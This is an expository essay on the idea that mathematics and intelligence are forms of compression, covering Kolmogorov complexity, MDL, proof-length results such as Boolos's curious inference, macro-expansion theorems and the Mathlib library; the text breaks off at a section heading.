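# Compression as an account of mathematics and of intelligence

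## What compression is and what the two claims say

Compression replaces a description with a shorter one from which a reader can recover the original. Engineers use it to store files and send pictures. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have also used it to explain other things, including mathematics and intelligence, and these two explanations often appear together.

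Deduction from a set of axioms yields an endless supply of theorems, almost all of no interest. The first claim is that mathematicians search these theorems for patterns they can state briefly, and that their discoveries are such patterns. The second claim is that general intelligence, in minds and machines, is the ability to compress. General intelligence here means the ability to cope with many kinds of problems, including new ones. Someone who sees the rule behind a column of numbers no longer needs to remember the column, and on this view the rest of learning and reasoning works the same way.

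Compression can be exact (lossless) or approximate (lossy). Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a table of the heights from which an object was dropped and the times it took to land. Newton's law relates the heights and times by a second-degree polynomial, so a shorter description can list the polynomial's coefficients, the heights, and the small differences between the measured and predicted times. This description is lossless because a reader can rebuild the table from it exactly. Without the differences, the description is even shorter, but it is lossy because the reader can recover only approximate times. We can't tell from the shortness of the description whether the differences are measurement error or an early sign of air resistance.

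### Prediction and code length

The code length of a description is the number of bits it takes. Code length is linked to prediction because short codewords and high probabilities are both limited in number. There are only two strings of one bit, four of two bits and eight of three, so a code can give short codewords to only a few outcomes. Similarly, at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more. Grünwald shows that the correspondence between code lengths and probabilities is exact apart from rounding. Every probability distribution yields a code in which an outcome of probability p takes −log2 p bits, and every code in which no codeword is the beginning of another yields a distribution.

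If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a head carries −log2 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, of information. A tail is less likely, so it carries more: −log2 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.469 bits per flip, which is called the entropy of the coin. Recording 1,000 flips at one bit each takes 1,000 bits. A sender and receiver who both know the bias can encode them in about 469 bits, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can do better on average.

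A codeword can't be 0.152 bits long, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, gives heads the lower nine-tenths and tails the upper tenth, and keeps the part that matches the first flip. It then divides that part in the same proportions for the second flip, and so on. The sequence heads, tails, heads narrows the interval to [0, 0.9), then to [0.81, 0.9), then to [0.81, 0.891). The width of the last interval, 0.081, equals the probability of the sequence. The sender transmits enough binary digits to identify a range inside that interval. Here 1101 is enough, because every binary fraction that begins 0.1101 lies between 0.8125 and 0.875. More likely sequences leave wider intervals, which generally take fewer digits to specify.

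Encoding three flips in four bits saves no space. But *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains that the overhead is at most two bits for the entire message, however long, so it hardly matters over 1,000 flips.

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training lowers the sum of −log2 of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. That sum is the length in bits of the text when arithmetic coding encodes it using those probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that ordinary language model training already optimizes for maximum compression.

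Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. The natural method gives a text with an L-bit codeword a probability of 2^−L. Mazor, Morgan and Pass prove that this method works efficiently and without loss when the compressor is monotone, meaning that the codewords are in the same dictionary order as the original texts. Their construction decodes random bits. A random string begins with a given L-bit codeword with probability 2^−L, so decoding produces each text at least as often as its code length implies. Because the compressor preserves dictionary order, a fast search can add up the probabilities of all texts that begin in a given way.

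Without the order, the equivalence can fail if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). Mazor and colleagues show that, in that case, some compressors reach the theoretical optimum on data where every efficient predictor does badly, by a margin that grows in proportion to the length of the data. For example, suppose each file consists of a long random-looking string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor equipped with the generator can keep only the key, but a predictor that reads from left to right with limited computing time cannot in practice distinguish the string from noise. Prediction and compression are therefore interchangeable in terms of code lengths and probabilities, but not for every pair of programs that must run in reasonable time.

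### The shortest program

The coin's regularity is statistical, and many regularities are not. The string 0001 repeated 2,500 times is 10,000 bits long, and a one-line program prints it. To cover regularity of any kind, theorists define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts on a fixed universal machine U, a machine that can run any program at all:

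K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Because there are few short programs, any description method fixed in advance shortens fewer than one string in a million by more than 20 bits. A highly compressible string is therefore a rare exception.

The lengths in this definition depend on the choice of machine. The invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff proved independently in the 1960s, limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x. The proof uses a program for U that simulates V. Putting this simulator in front of any program for V makes U print what V would have printed. This adds only the length of the simulator, which does not depend on x, and the same argument works in the other direction.

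The theorem does not limit how large c can be. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. But a mathematical definition may be only a line or two long, and a difference of a few hundred bits could exceed its complexity.

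There is also no program that computes K. To find the shortest program for x one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print, but some of them never halt, and no general method can tell which. One can only approach K from above, by running candidates side by side and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate falls over time, and in general nobody can know when it has reached the bottom. (Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, is uncomputable too.)

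### Paying for the model

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which goes back to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, is a practical retreat from this ideal. In place of all programs it considers a limited family of models whose code lengths anyone can work out, and it selects the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M),

the length of the model plus the length of the data D given the model. The model compresses the data only if this sum is smaller than L(D), the length of the data with no model at all.

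The 469 bits for the coin assumed that the receiver knows the bias. Otherwise the sender has to state it. The number of heads in 1,000 flips has 1,001 possible values, so stating it requires log2 1001, or about 10 bits, and a record with exactly 900 heads takes 479 bits in total. With 500 heads, stating the bias adds 10 bits and saves none, so the total is 1,010 bits and it is better to send the flips as they are. With this code, stating the bias starts to shorten the message at 559 heads. The MDL rule treats any weaker bias as noise, which guards against mistaking chance for a pattern.

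The 10 bits depend partly on the choice of code. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) compares several codes for this case. Stating the bias in steps of a thousandth is more precise than necessary, since 1,000 flips cannot separate 0.900 from 0.901. A cleverer code uses roughly ½ log2 n bits for the bias, here about 5, for a total of 474. One can also state the number of heads in 10 bits and then give the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that many heads. The position takes about 464 bits, which again makes 474.

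For a coin, the choice of code changes the total description length by about one per cent. Grünwald warns that the choice can matter much more with richer hypotheses, because L(M) may be very large under one code and quite short under another, which puts the procedure in danger of becoming arbitrary. Anyone who holds that mathematicians, or brains, minimise description length therefore needs to explain which language the descriptions use.

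The problem is acute for neural networks. A receiver needs the network to decode the message, so strictly its parameters should count toward the message's length, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. Prequential coding accounts for the parameters without writing them down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe it using Alice, who wants to send the labels for a set of examples, and Bob, who has only the examples. Both start with the same untrained network and training procedure. Alice encodes a first batch of labels using the untrained network's probabilities, and both of them train on that batch. She then encodes the next batch with the improved network, and they repeat the process until all the labels are sent. Bob ends up with the labels and the trained network without receiving any parameters. The early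 batches take extra bits to encode because the network's predictions are still poor, and those bits are how the message's length reflects what the network had to learn.

The same procedure works on the coin. A learner that begins with even odds and adjusts them after every flip again needs 474 bits for the record with 900 heads, about 5 more than someone who knew the bias from the start. Boullé and colleagues note that this predictive code and the list of sequences have the same length. The 474 bits don't include the assumption that the flips come from one coin with a constant bias. In Bob's case, the count leaves out the network's design and the way to train it.

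### Names, programs and running time

A simpler way to shorten a text is to give a short name to whatever repeats in it. Wolff (2018), in *Mathematics as information compression via the matching and unification of patterns*, gives the example of a text in which the word INFORMATION recurs. A dictionary stores the word once under the code "w62", and the code replaces the word throughout the text. A name that replaces a longer string is called a macro. Definitions and lemmas shorten mathematical texts in the same way, since an author can cite a lemma instead of copying out its proof.

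Naming repeated parts is a much weaker form of compression than writing a short program, as the digits of π show. A program of fixed size that sums an infinite series can print the first n digits given only n, which takes about log2 n bits. The first million digits of π therefore have a very small Kolmogorov complexity. Yet *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) points out that no known naming of repeated strings shortens them. The known digits behave statistically like random ones. Each block of six digits turns up about as often as any other, so a name that singles out one block among a million has to be about as long as the block itself. The program does better because it computes the digits instead of relying on repetition among them. But any text that names shorten a great deal also has a short program, which consists of the dictionary and the instruction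 to expand it.

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other, because the two usually concern different kinds of compression. The mathematical claim, at least as Aksenov and colleagues put it, is about compression by names. The intelligence claim is usually about compression by programs or predictors, which can exploit regularities that no dictionary of names captures.

Code length also leaves out time. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time a universal machine needs to produce an object from a description of nearly minimal length. Bennett restates the exact definition in the essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. Any explanation in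 which such an object arises in less than time d must therefore include at least s bits of arbitrary assumption.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes a random string as shallow because the shortest way to produce it is to copy it out, which is fast. A long row of zeros is also shallow, since a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, though Bennett notes that this is unproven. The obvious short program computes π, discards the first million digits and prints the next million, and he knew of no short program that was also fast. Texts shortened only by using names are always shallow because, as Aksenov and colleagues observe, the time needed to expand the names grows at most in proportion to the length of the result.

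Running time matters to the mathematical claim because formal mathematics as a whole already has a very short description. A program that starts from the axioms, applies every rule in every possible way and prints each theorem it derives would fit on a few pages. The program is useless to mathematicians because it takes far too long to reach the theorems they care about and doesn't distinguish them from the rest. A defensible version of the claim has to be about descriptions that are short and that people can also expand and use.

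### What exactly the claims assert

The mathematical claim has at least two readings. Wolff claims that much of mathematics, "perhaps all of it", is a set of techniques for compressing information, together with their application. One technique on Wolff's list is run-length coding, which replaces a repeated item with a single copy and a count. Multiplication fits that description well, since 7 × 8 stands for a sum of seven eights. Aksenov and colleagues separate formal mathematics, which is everything that follows from the axioms, from human mathematics, the vanishingly small part of it that people find and value. They argue that human mathematics is distinguished by how far nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can shorten it.

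The two readings are open to different objections. Wolff's is about what mathematical notation and operations do, and it could be true even if all of formal mathematics were equally compressible. Aksenov and colleagues make a comparison, and their reading fails if the theorems nobody wants compress as well as the ones in textbooks. That makes their reading riskier and easier to test.

The intelligence claim comes in three strengths. On the identity reading, intelligence is compression. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace this idea through a large literature and use Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression" to sum it up. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Rae argued in a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", that compression is a synonym of intelligence and not merely a correlate. *ARC-AGI Without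 Pretraining* (2025) says that the same premise underlies the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as far as they can.

The sufficiency reading is that enough compression brings intelligence with it, whatever intelligence may be. Queloz and Beckmann attribute it to Ilya Sutskever, a leading figure in the development of large language models. He illustrates it with a detective story, arguing that a system that predicts the ending accurately must have worked out the facts, lies and motives that lead there. A zip program compresses a novel without grasping the plot, but a defender can always reply that it does not compress the novel very well. Unless defenders specify how much compression is enough, and of what data, it is hard to see what could count against the claim.

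The necessity reading is the most cautious. It holds only that nothing can be intelligent without compressing, so zip programs, which compress without being intelligent, are not counterexamples. Queloz and Beckmann come close to this reading in the case of understanding. They think that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts fit together, and that such a model makes prediction possible, which in turn makes compression possible. On their view, compression is the model's "representational shadow". Anyone who accepts the identity reading must also accept sufficiency and necessity. But compression could be necessary for intelligence, and so always accompany it, without explaining it.

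All these readings leave open whether compression finds structure or builds it. Finding structure means picking out a shorter description of existing data that the available language already allows. The coin calculation did only this, since the record of flips and the notion of a constant bias were already supplied, and all that remained was to select one value out of 1,001. Building structure means producing a concept, method or problem that was not among the candidates and that lets people write descriptions they could not write before. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that prediction and compression always rely on structures that came from somewhere else, and they count Newton's laws as structure that somebody generated, not as a refinement of earlier compression.

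The distinction is not always clear. Even adding "w62" to a dictionary enlarges the language by one word. The list of all programs, over which Kolmogorov complexity takes its minimum, in principle includes one for every concept that a program can express. It is debatable whether a concept that nobody has yet picked out of that infinite list is there to be found or still has to be built.

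## The case that mathematics looks for what definitions can shorten

### Economy of thought

The mathematical claim is older than information theory. Henri Poincaré made a version of it in an address that, according to Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, Jean-Gaston Darboux presented to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Rome in 1908. A mathematician can combine the available elements in millions of ways, and nobody could keep all the results. Poincaré (1908), in *Poincaré on the future of mathematics*, argues that a fact is worth keeping in proportion to the thought it saves. Someone once worked out, perhaps with pebbles, that 6 times 7 is 42, and recorded it. The calculation took two minutes, but without the record, a million people would have spent two million minutes repeating it.

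General results save more work than single sums, and sometimes a new term is enough to save it. Poincaré recalls a family of exact but long arguments in analysis that mathematicians had to keep repeating. Then somebody thought of the term "uniformity of convergence", and they could assume the arguments instead. This is the background to his remark that "mathematics is the art of giving the same name to different things". If the things have the same form, a proof about one applies to the others without a change of wording.

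Poincaré, though, measures the amount of thought rather than the number of bits. He holds that the most valuable analogies are those no formula can express, and that order has value only when it is unexpected. Neither remark fits easily into a theory of description length.

The topologist William Thurston wrote in *Mathematical Education* (1990) that mathematics is "amazingly compressible". People may struggle through an idea step by step for a long time, he argued, but once they see it as a whole, they can remember it and use it as a single step in other thinking. His example comes from fifth grade, when he realised that the answer to 134 divided by 29 is 134/29. He had seen such a division as a tedious chore, but now he could treat the answer as an object that needed no further work. The fraction is hardly shorter than the question, but it saves a long division whose decimals start to repeat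 only after 28 places.

So it is debatable whether Thurston's compression is compression in the sense of a shorter description. *The human brain and mathematics* (2021) accepts his account of what learning mathematics is like, but suspects that the compression he describes has little to do with removing redundancy. On that view, the brain forms "mental units" that are only indirectly related to repetition in the material. If this is right, Thurston's testimony is weak evidence about code lengths, though it is still good evidence about how mathematics feels to people who understand it.

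Wolff connects mathematics directly to code lengths by listing compression techniques that mathematics uses. One is a schema with blanks, which Wolff illustrates with a café menu, where the framework of starter, main course and pudding stays the same and each order fills in the blanks. A formula with variables, such as the law of falling bodies, works the same way. Another technique is to record a property once, at the most general level where it holds. Someone who records that mammals have fur need not repeat it for cats, dogs and rabbits.

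*Mathematics and Logic as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search* (Wolff, 2018) explicitly bases the list on the working hypothesis that all redundancy is ultimately the repetition of patterns. Wolff concedes that the digits of π are an awkward case, because nobody can see what repeats in them. He offers the whole proposal as a conjecture supported by examples. The examples establish that mathematical notation compresses information. But menus and zoology textbooks use the same devices, so the examples don't explain what is special about mathematics or why mathematicians prefer some theorems to others.

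### One proof for many groups

The concept of a group shows what such a device can do inside mathematics. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set, subject to three conditions. Moving the brackets makes no difference, so (ab)c = a(bc). One member, the identity e, leaves every member unchanged when combined with it. Each member a has an inverse, which combines with a to give e.

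The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −a as the inverse of a. The eight rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same form a group, where combining two of them means doing one after the other. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects.

Suppose that b and c are both inverses of a. Then

b = b(ac) = (ba)c = c,

so a member can have only one inverse. The argument mentions neither numbers nor squares nor rearrangements, and it settles the matter for all of them. Without the concept, someone would have to prove the same thing about each.

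That fact is easy enough to prove three times. A deeper one follows from a theorem of Lagrange. In a group with N members, combining N copies of any one member gives the identity. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so repeating any one shuffle 120 times puts everything back where it started. For a prime number p, the nonzero remainders on division by p form a group of p − 1 members under multiplication, so a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p whenever p does not divide a. This is Fermat's little theorem. With p = 7 and a = 3, 3⁶ is 729, or 7 × 104 + 1. The same proof covers both the shuffles and the remainders, a connection few people would guess.

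Proving 20 facts about each of 10 structures takes 200 separate proofs, or 20 general proofs and 10 checks that the structures are groups. The second total is the number of facts plus the number of structures, rather than their product, so the saving grows with every new fact and every new structure. For one fact about one structure, the concept only adds a definition and a check to a proof that the mathematician has to write anyway. Like a statement of a coin's bias, a definition shortens the whole only if it saves more length than it adds.

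Somebody had to notice that the cases were alike before a definition could shorten the proofs about them. According to Groupprops' *History of groups*, early workers used associativity (the condition on brackets) without stating it, and they failed to recognise the same group when it arose in two different contexts. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, suggest that most central notions of mathematics, such as groups and vector spaces, came from the observation that many proofs share steps. They add that they can say little about such complicated histories with their own methods. The shared steps were not literally repeated strings of symbols, so a reader had to decide which details to ignore before a proof about rearrangements and a proof about remainders would look alike.

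### What a lemma saves

Proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, gives exact results about how much lemmas, or named intermediate results, can shorten proofs. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in the standard systems of first-order logic, anything provable with cuts is provable without them. A mechanical procedure replaces each use of a lemma with the lemma's proof, though the resulting proof can be longer.

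Hetzl and colleagues work through a simple case. Suppose that an object a has some property P, and that whenever x has P, so does the next object, f(x). The task is to prove that the object 1,024 steps after a has P. Without lemmas, the proof has to go through all 1,024 steps. With lemmas, one can first prove that whenever x has P, so does the object two steps later. Applying this lemma twice proves the same for four steps, and applying that result twice proves it for eight. Ten lemmas of constant length are enough for 1,024 steps, and twenty are enough for more than a million. Hetzl and colleagues compare the proof with lemmas to writing a number in binary, and the proof without them to writing it as a row of strokes.

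Not every lemma shortens a proof. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, shows that a lemma used u times, with a proof of size p, saves space when (u − 1)p is greater than u + 1. A lemma with a proof of size 10 therefore saves space from its second use. A lemma used only once never does, because naming it adds length and there is no repetition to remove. Single-use lemmas, which organise an argument without shortening it, make up 74% of the intermediate claims inside the proofs of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics.

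In the worst case, doing without lemmas lengthens a proof far more than exponentially. Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 found families of theorems whose proofs with lemmas have length roughly n, while every proof without lemmas is as long as a tower of exponentials of height n. Towers of height 1 to 4 equal 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the tower of height 5 has 19,729 digits. *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction* (2016) explains that lemmas of the form "for every x, such-and-such holds" can shorten a proof at most exponentially. Shortening it further requires lemmas that alternate "for every" and "there is", such as "for every x there is a y".

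The logician George Boolos wanted a single case and not a family. In "A Curious Inference" (1987) he used a function f that we can read as acting on whole numbers from 1 upwards:

f(x, 1) = 2

f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2

f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

Two more premises are that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The last two premises give D to every number one can count up to, but the function grows very fast. The first row, f(1, y), is 2y. The second is 2^y, and the third is a tower of y twos. In the fourth row, f(4, 3) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. A proof without lemmas has to count up to f(5, 5), so its length is of the order of f(5, 5), as Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) report in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*. Boolos also showed that in the first-order system of a standard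 logic textbook, which does allow intermediate results, any derivation has at least f(4, 4) symbols, too many for anyone to write down in this universe.

Yet there is a proof that takes a few pages in full formal detail. It uses second-order logic, which can talk about all sets of objects as well as the objects themselves. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. A number is natural if it belongs to every inductive set. The things with property D form an inductive set, so every natural number has D. To prove that f(5, 5) has D, it is therefore enough to show that f(5, 5) is natural.

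Call row x good if f(x, y) is natural for every natural y. Row 1 is good because it starts at 2 and goes up in twos. Now suppose that row x is good. The first entry of row x + 1 is 2, which is natural. Its entry at y + 1 is f(x, f(x + 1, y)), so if its entry at y is natural, its entry at y + 1 is too, because row x is good. The values of y that give natural entries in row x + 1 therefore form an inductive set, which includes every natural number, so row x + 1 is good. Applying this step four times from row 1 shows that row 5 is good. Since 5 is natural, this proves that f(5, 5) is natural without calculating it.

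*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) rightly separates a result about the length of proofs without cuts from one about expressive power. The textbook system had lemmas, but they were not enough. The decisive gain came from a definition, "inductive", that quantifies over sets and has no equivalent in the first-order language. When Benzmüller and colleagues gave automated theorem provers this definition and one other, the programs found all the lemmas themselves. Given one suitable shorthand instead of two, the prover E took only a few milliseconds. Without such shorthand, the provers available in 2022 could not solve the problem.

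Boolos's inference strongly supports the idea that a good definition can save an astronomical number of steps. It is weaker evidence that mathematicians usually save that many, because Boolos designed it to be extreme and mathematicians have no interest in its conclusion.

### Numbers, strings and macros

None of this yet distinguishes human mathematics from the rest of formal mathematics. That requires a picture of the whole. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, imagine every provable statement as a point in a network, with links showing which statements follow from which others by a single rule. They use a deliberately silly example to show how quickly the network grows. If you join every pair of ten theorems with the word "and", then keep doing the same with the results, you get 100 new theorems after one round, 10,000 after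 two and 10¹⁶ after four, ignoring small factors. The number of theorems grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, and human mathematics is only a small part of this network.

Aksenov, Freedman and colleagues call this ribbon "soft and squishy", meaning compressible. Their model uses monoids and leaves out nearly everything about proofs except symbols and names. A monoid is like a group without the inverses. It is a set whose members can be combined, where grouping doesn't affect the result and combining anything with the empty member leaves it unchanged. Every member is a combination of a few basic symbols, and its length is the number of basic symbols in it.

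The members of a free monoid are strings, so ab and ba are different. In a free abelian monoid, order does not matter, so a member is determined by how many copies of each symbol it has. The free abelian monoid on one symbol is the whole numbers, where 5 is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and has length five.

Macros enter the model as extra symbols. To measure how much a set of macros helps, Aksenov and colleagues define the expansion function f(s), which is unrelated to Boolos's f. It is the largest r such that every member of length up to r can be written with at most s symbols, macros included. Because the definition covers every member, a set of macros doesn't score higher for shortening some members if it leaves others of the same length untouched.

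The first theorem is about place notation. The basic symbol is 1, and the macros 10, 100, 1,000 and so on each count as one symbol. Writing 365 takes three hundreds, six tens and five ones, or 14 symbols, and in general a number needs as many symbols as the sum of its digits. With at most 27 symbols, one can write every number up to 1,998, compared with only 27 without macros. Numbers up to 998 need at most 26 symbols, and 999 needs 27. Adding 1,000 to a number takes only one more symbol, so the numbers from 1,000 to 1,998 also need at most 27, while 1,999 needs 28.

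| Symbols allowed | Reach without macros | Reach with powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 18 | 18 | 198 |
| 27 | 27 | 1,998 |
| 36 | 36 | 19,998 |

Every nine extra symbols multiply the reach by about ten. For the whole numbers and any base b from two upwards, the theorem states that

b^(s/(b−1) − 1) ≤ f(s) ≤ b · b^(s/(b−1)),

so the reach grows exponentially in s. (Whether a choice of base is found or made is a separate question.) The proof is the calculation above in general form. A number up to r has about log r digits, each of which costs at most b − 1 symbols, and the numbers made up entirely of the highest digit show that one cannot do much better. Everyday notation is shorter still, because it also has names for 2 to 9 and lets a digit's position stand for the power of ten.

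This takes very few macros. There are only three powers of ten from ten up to 1,998, and six up to a million. The macros can be sparse as long as they continue indefinitely. If they stopped at 100, each further symbol would eventually add only 100 to the reach. With all the square numbers as macros, four symbols are enough for any natural number, by a theorem of Lagrange's. For instance, 1,998 is 44² + 7² + 3² + 2². But this requires 999 names up to a million instead of six. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics works near the sparse end of this range, since people can remember only so many concepts.

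Strings behave differently. Two letters, a and b, and 1,022 macros of any kind make 1,024 symbols. There are 1,024^s, or 2^(10s), expressions of s symbols, and including shorter expressions adds only about a thousandth to the total. There are 2^r strings of r letters, so if r is greater than 10s, some strings have no expression of s symbols or fewer. A hundred symbols, for example, are not enough to express every string of 1,001 letters. No choice of 1,022 macros can shorten every string by more than a factor of ten.

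Naming all 1,020 strings of two to nine letters nearly achieves that factor, because one can then write any string in blocks of nine. Doubling the number of symbols to 2,048 raises the ceiling only from ten to eleven, and a ceiling of twenty takes more than a million symbols. By contrast, the three macros 10, 100 and 1,000 extend the reach of 27 symbols by a factor of 74.

The fourth theorem in the paper extends this counting argument to infinite sets of macros. If the number of macros of length ℓ grows no faster than some fixed power of ℓ, then f(s) is less than ds for some constant d. With one macro of every length, which is far more macros than the powers of ten provide, the theorem's formula gives d = 9 for strings over a two-letter alphabet. Faster expansion requires a vast dictionary. Aksenov and colleagues show that a suitable random set of macros achieves it, but at a length of 100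 letters their construction needs more than 10²⁹ macros.

The difference depends on how many distinct elements the macros must express. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of 100 letters in a and b, but if order does not matter, only the number of a's distinguishes them, which leaves 101 cases. A few macros can be combined into enough short expressions to cover every element when the number of elements grows polynomially with length, but not when it grows exponentially. Order matters only because it affects this count. Aksenov and colleagues describe a monoid of matrices in which order matters but growth is still polynomial, and there a sparse set of macros again gives exponential expansion.

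Aksenov and colleagues infer from this that human mathematics grows polynomially inside a formal mathematics that grows exponentially. This is a stronger claim than saying that human mathematics is a tiny part of the whole, since a tiny part could still grow exponentially at a slower rate. The theorems do not imply the stronger claim. Order matters in formal proofs, which are strings, so the free monoid would seem the natural model for all of them, but Aksenov and colleagues prefer the abelian monoid for human mathematics because it fits their measurements of Mathlib better.

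A macro in the model is also weaker than a lemma, because it stands for one fixed string, whereas a lemma usually has blanks that can be filled in differently each time. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) comes closer to practice. It treats the theorems in set.mm, a library of proofs for the proof checker Metamath, as rules of a grammar that expand into full proofs. About a third of the proofs are nonlinear, which means that the rule copies whatever fills one of its blanks into more than one place. Grammars with such rules compress more strongly. Expanding nested macros without blanks can increase length only exponentially, so the model has no counterpart to the towers of Statman and Orevkov and, if anything, understates what definitions can do.

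### Why most theorems should resist

To set human mathematics apart, Aksenov and colleagues also need large regions of formal mathematics that no definitions can shorten, and they look for them among Boolean formulas. Such a formula combines variables that are either true or false using "and", "or" and "not". It is unsatisfiable if no assignment of values makes it true. The formula

(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B)

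is an example, because each of the four possible assignments violates one of its clauses. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. For some formulas a clever argument rules them all out at once. For a typical unsatisfiable formula, Aksenov and colleagues write, the shortest proofs are believed to be exponentially long, so that in effect one has to go through the cases. They add that a radical shortening of such proofs would contradict the assumption that P ≠ NP.

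That assumption is not quite right. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is in NP, because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. coNP is the class in which every "no" has a certificate of this kind.

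If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, the proof would serve as a certificate, and NP would equal coNP because every problem in NP translates into one about satisfiability. P = NP would not follow, as far as anyone knew when the paper appeared in March 2026, because a short proof can exist and still be hard to find. To conclude that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof, one has to assume that NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP and may be stronger. Nobody had proved either by then, though most complexity theorists believed both.

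Even NP ≠ coNP is weaker than what the argument needs. It implies only that, for any polynomial bound on proof length, some unsatisfiable formulas need longer proofs, and those proofs could still be much shorter than exponential. Extending the claim to typical formulas requires a further assumption about formulas chosen at random. The argument does fully cover definitions, because it applies to any kind of proof that a computer can check quickly, including proofs that introduce new names.

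Another example in the same paper needs no such assumption. It concerns the statement that a rich, consistent formal system contains no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, where k is a large number. If k has a short description, so does the statement. Pavel Pudlák proved in the 1980s that any proof of the statement within the system has length at least on the order of √k. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that bound is around 10⁵⁰ symbols, and no definitions can shorten a proof below it. But how far a proof can be shortened always depends on the axioms. With a new axiom, a stronger system that proves the first one consistent can prove the statement for every k at once, in a few lines.

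Gregory Chaitin's number Ω takes incompressibility further. Fix a universal machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, and feed it random bits from coin flips. Ω is the probability that it eventually halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt.

A halting program of three bits contributes 1/8 to the halting probability, because three coin flips produce it one time in eight. The exact value of the total depends on the machine, but its important property does not.

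Someone who knew the first n bits of Ω could run all programs side by side, adding each one's contribution as it halted, until the total reached the number given by those n bits. Any program of n bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because its contribution would push the total above Ω. The n bits therefore determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Someone could then use those programs' outputs to construct a string that no program of that size prints, so the n bits cannot have a description much shorter than n. The bits of Ω have no pattern that a program, or a dictionary of names, could use to shorten them.

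A sound formal system whose axioms and rules take N bits to state can therefore determine only about N bits of Ω. Each further bit requires adding about one bit of information to the axioms. The bits of Ω are thus precise mathematical truths that no theory can summarise, but they bear only indirectly on the claim about mathematics, because formal mathematics consists of what is deducible, and almost all facts about Ω's bits are not. Chaitin's result limits what any compression of mathematical truth could achieve, but it does not show that most theorems resist compression.

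Chaitin also proposed a "heuristic principle", that axioms cannot yield theorems much more complex than the axioms themselves. Taken literally, this is false. The few axioms of arithmetic yield n = n for every number n, including numbers with a billion random digits. A workable version has to allow for a theorem's length, and *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) proves a formal one. The counterexample also shows that incompressible theorems are easy to find. Most billion-digit numbers, like most long strings, are incompressible, so most of the statements n = n cannot be shortened much, though their proofs can, because "everything equals itself" covers them all. Anyone who says that an area of mathematics is hard to compress therefore has to specify whether they mean its statements or its proofs.

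Where they succeed, these arguments show that much of formal mathematics can't be shortened by definitions, but not that people value the part that can. For example, given any theorem A, we can define A₁ as "A and A", A₂ as "A₁ and A₁", and so on. After a hundred of these short definitions, A₁₀₀ stands for a theorem containing 2¹⁰⁰ copies of A. No mathematician values this theorem, even though definitions shorten it enormously.

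## What the Mathlib library shows, and whether compression measures mathematical interest

Worthless theorems can also compress well, so evidence for the mathematical claim has to come from mathematics that people value. Aksenov and colleagues looked for such evidence in Mathlib, a library written in the computer-checked language Lean. They treat Mathlib as a stand-in for human mathematics, but acknowledge that it is partly shaped by Lean's design and the contributors' habits.

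### Expanding half a million entries

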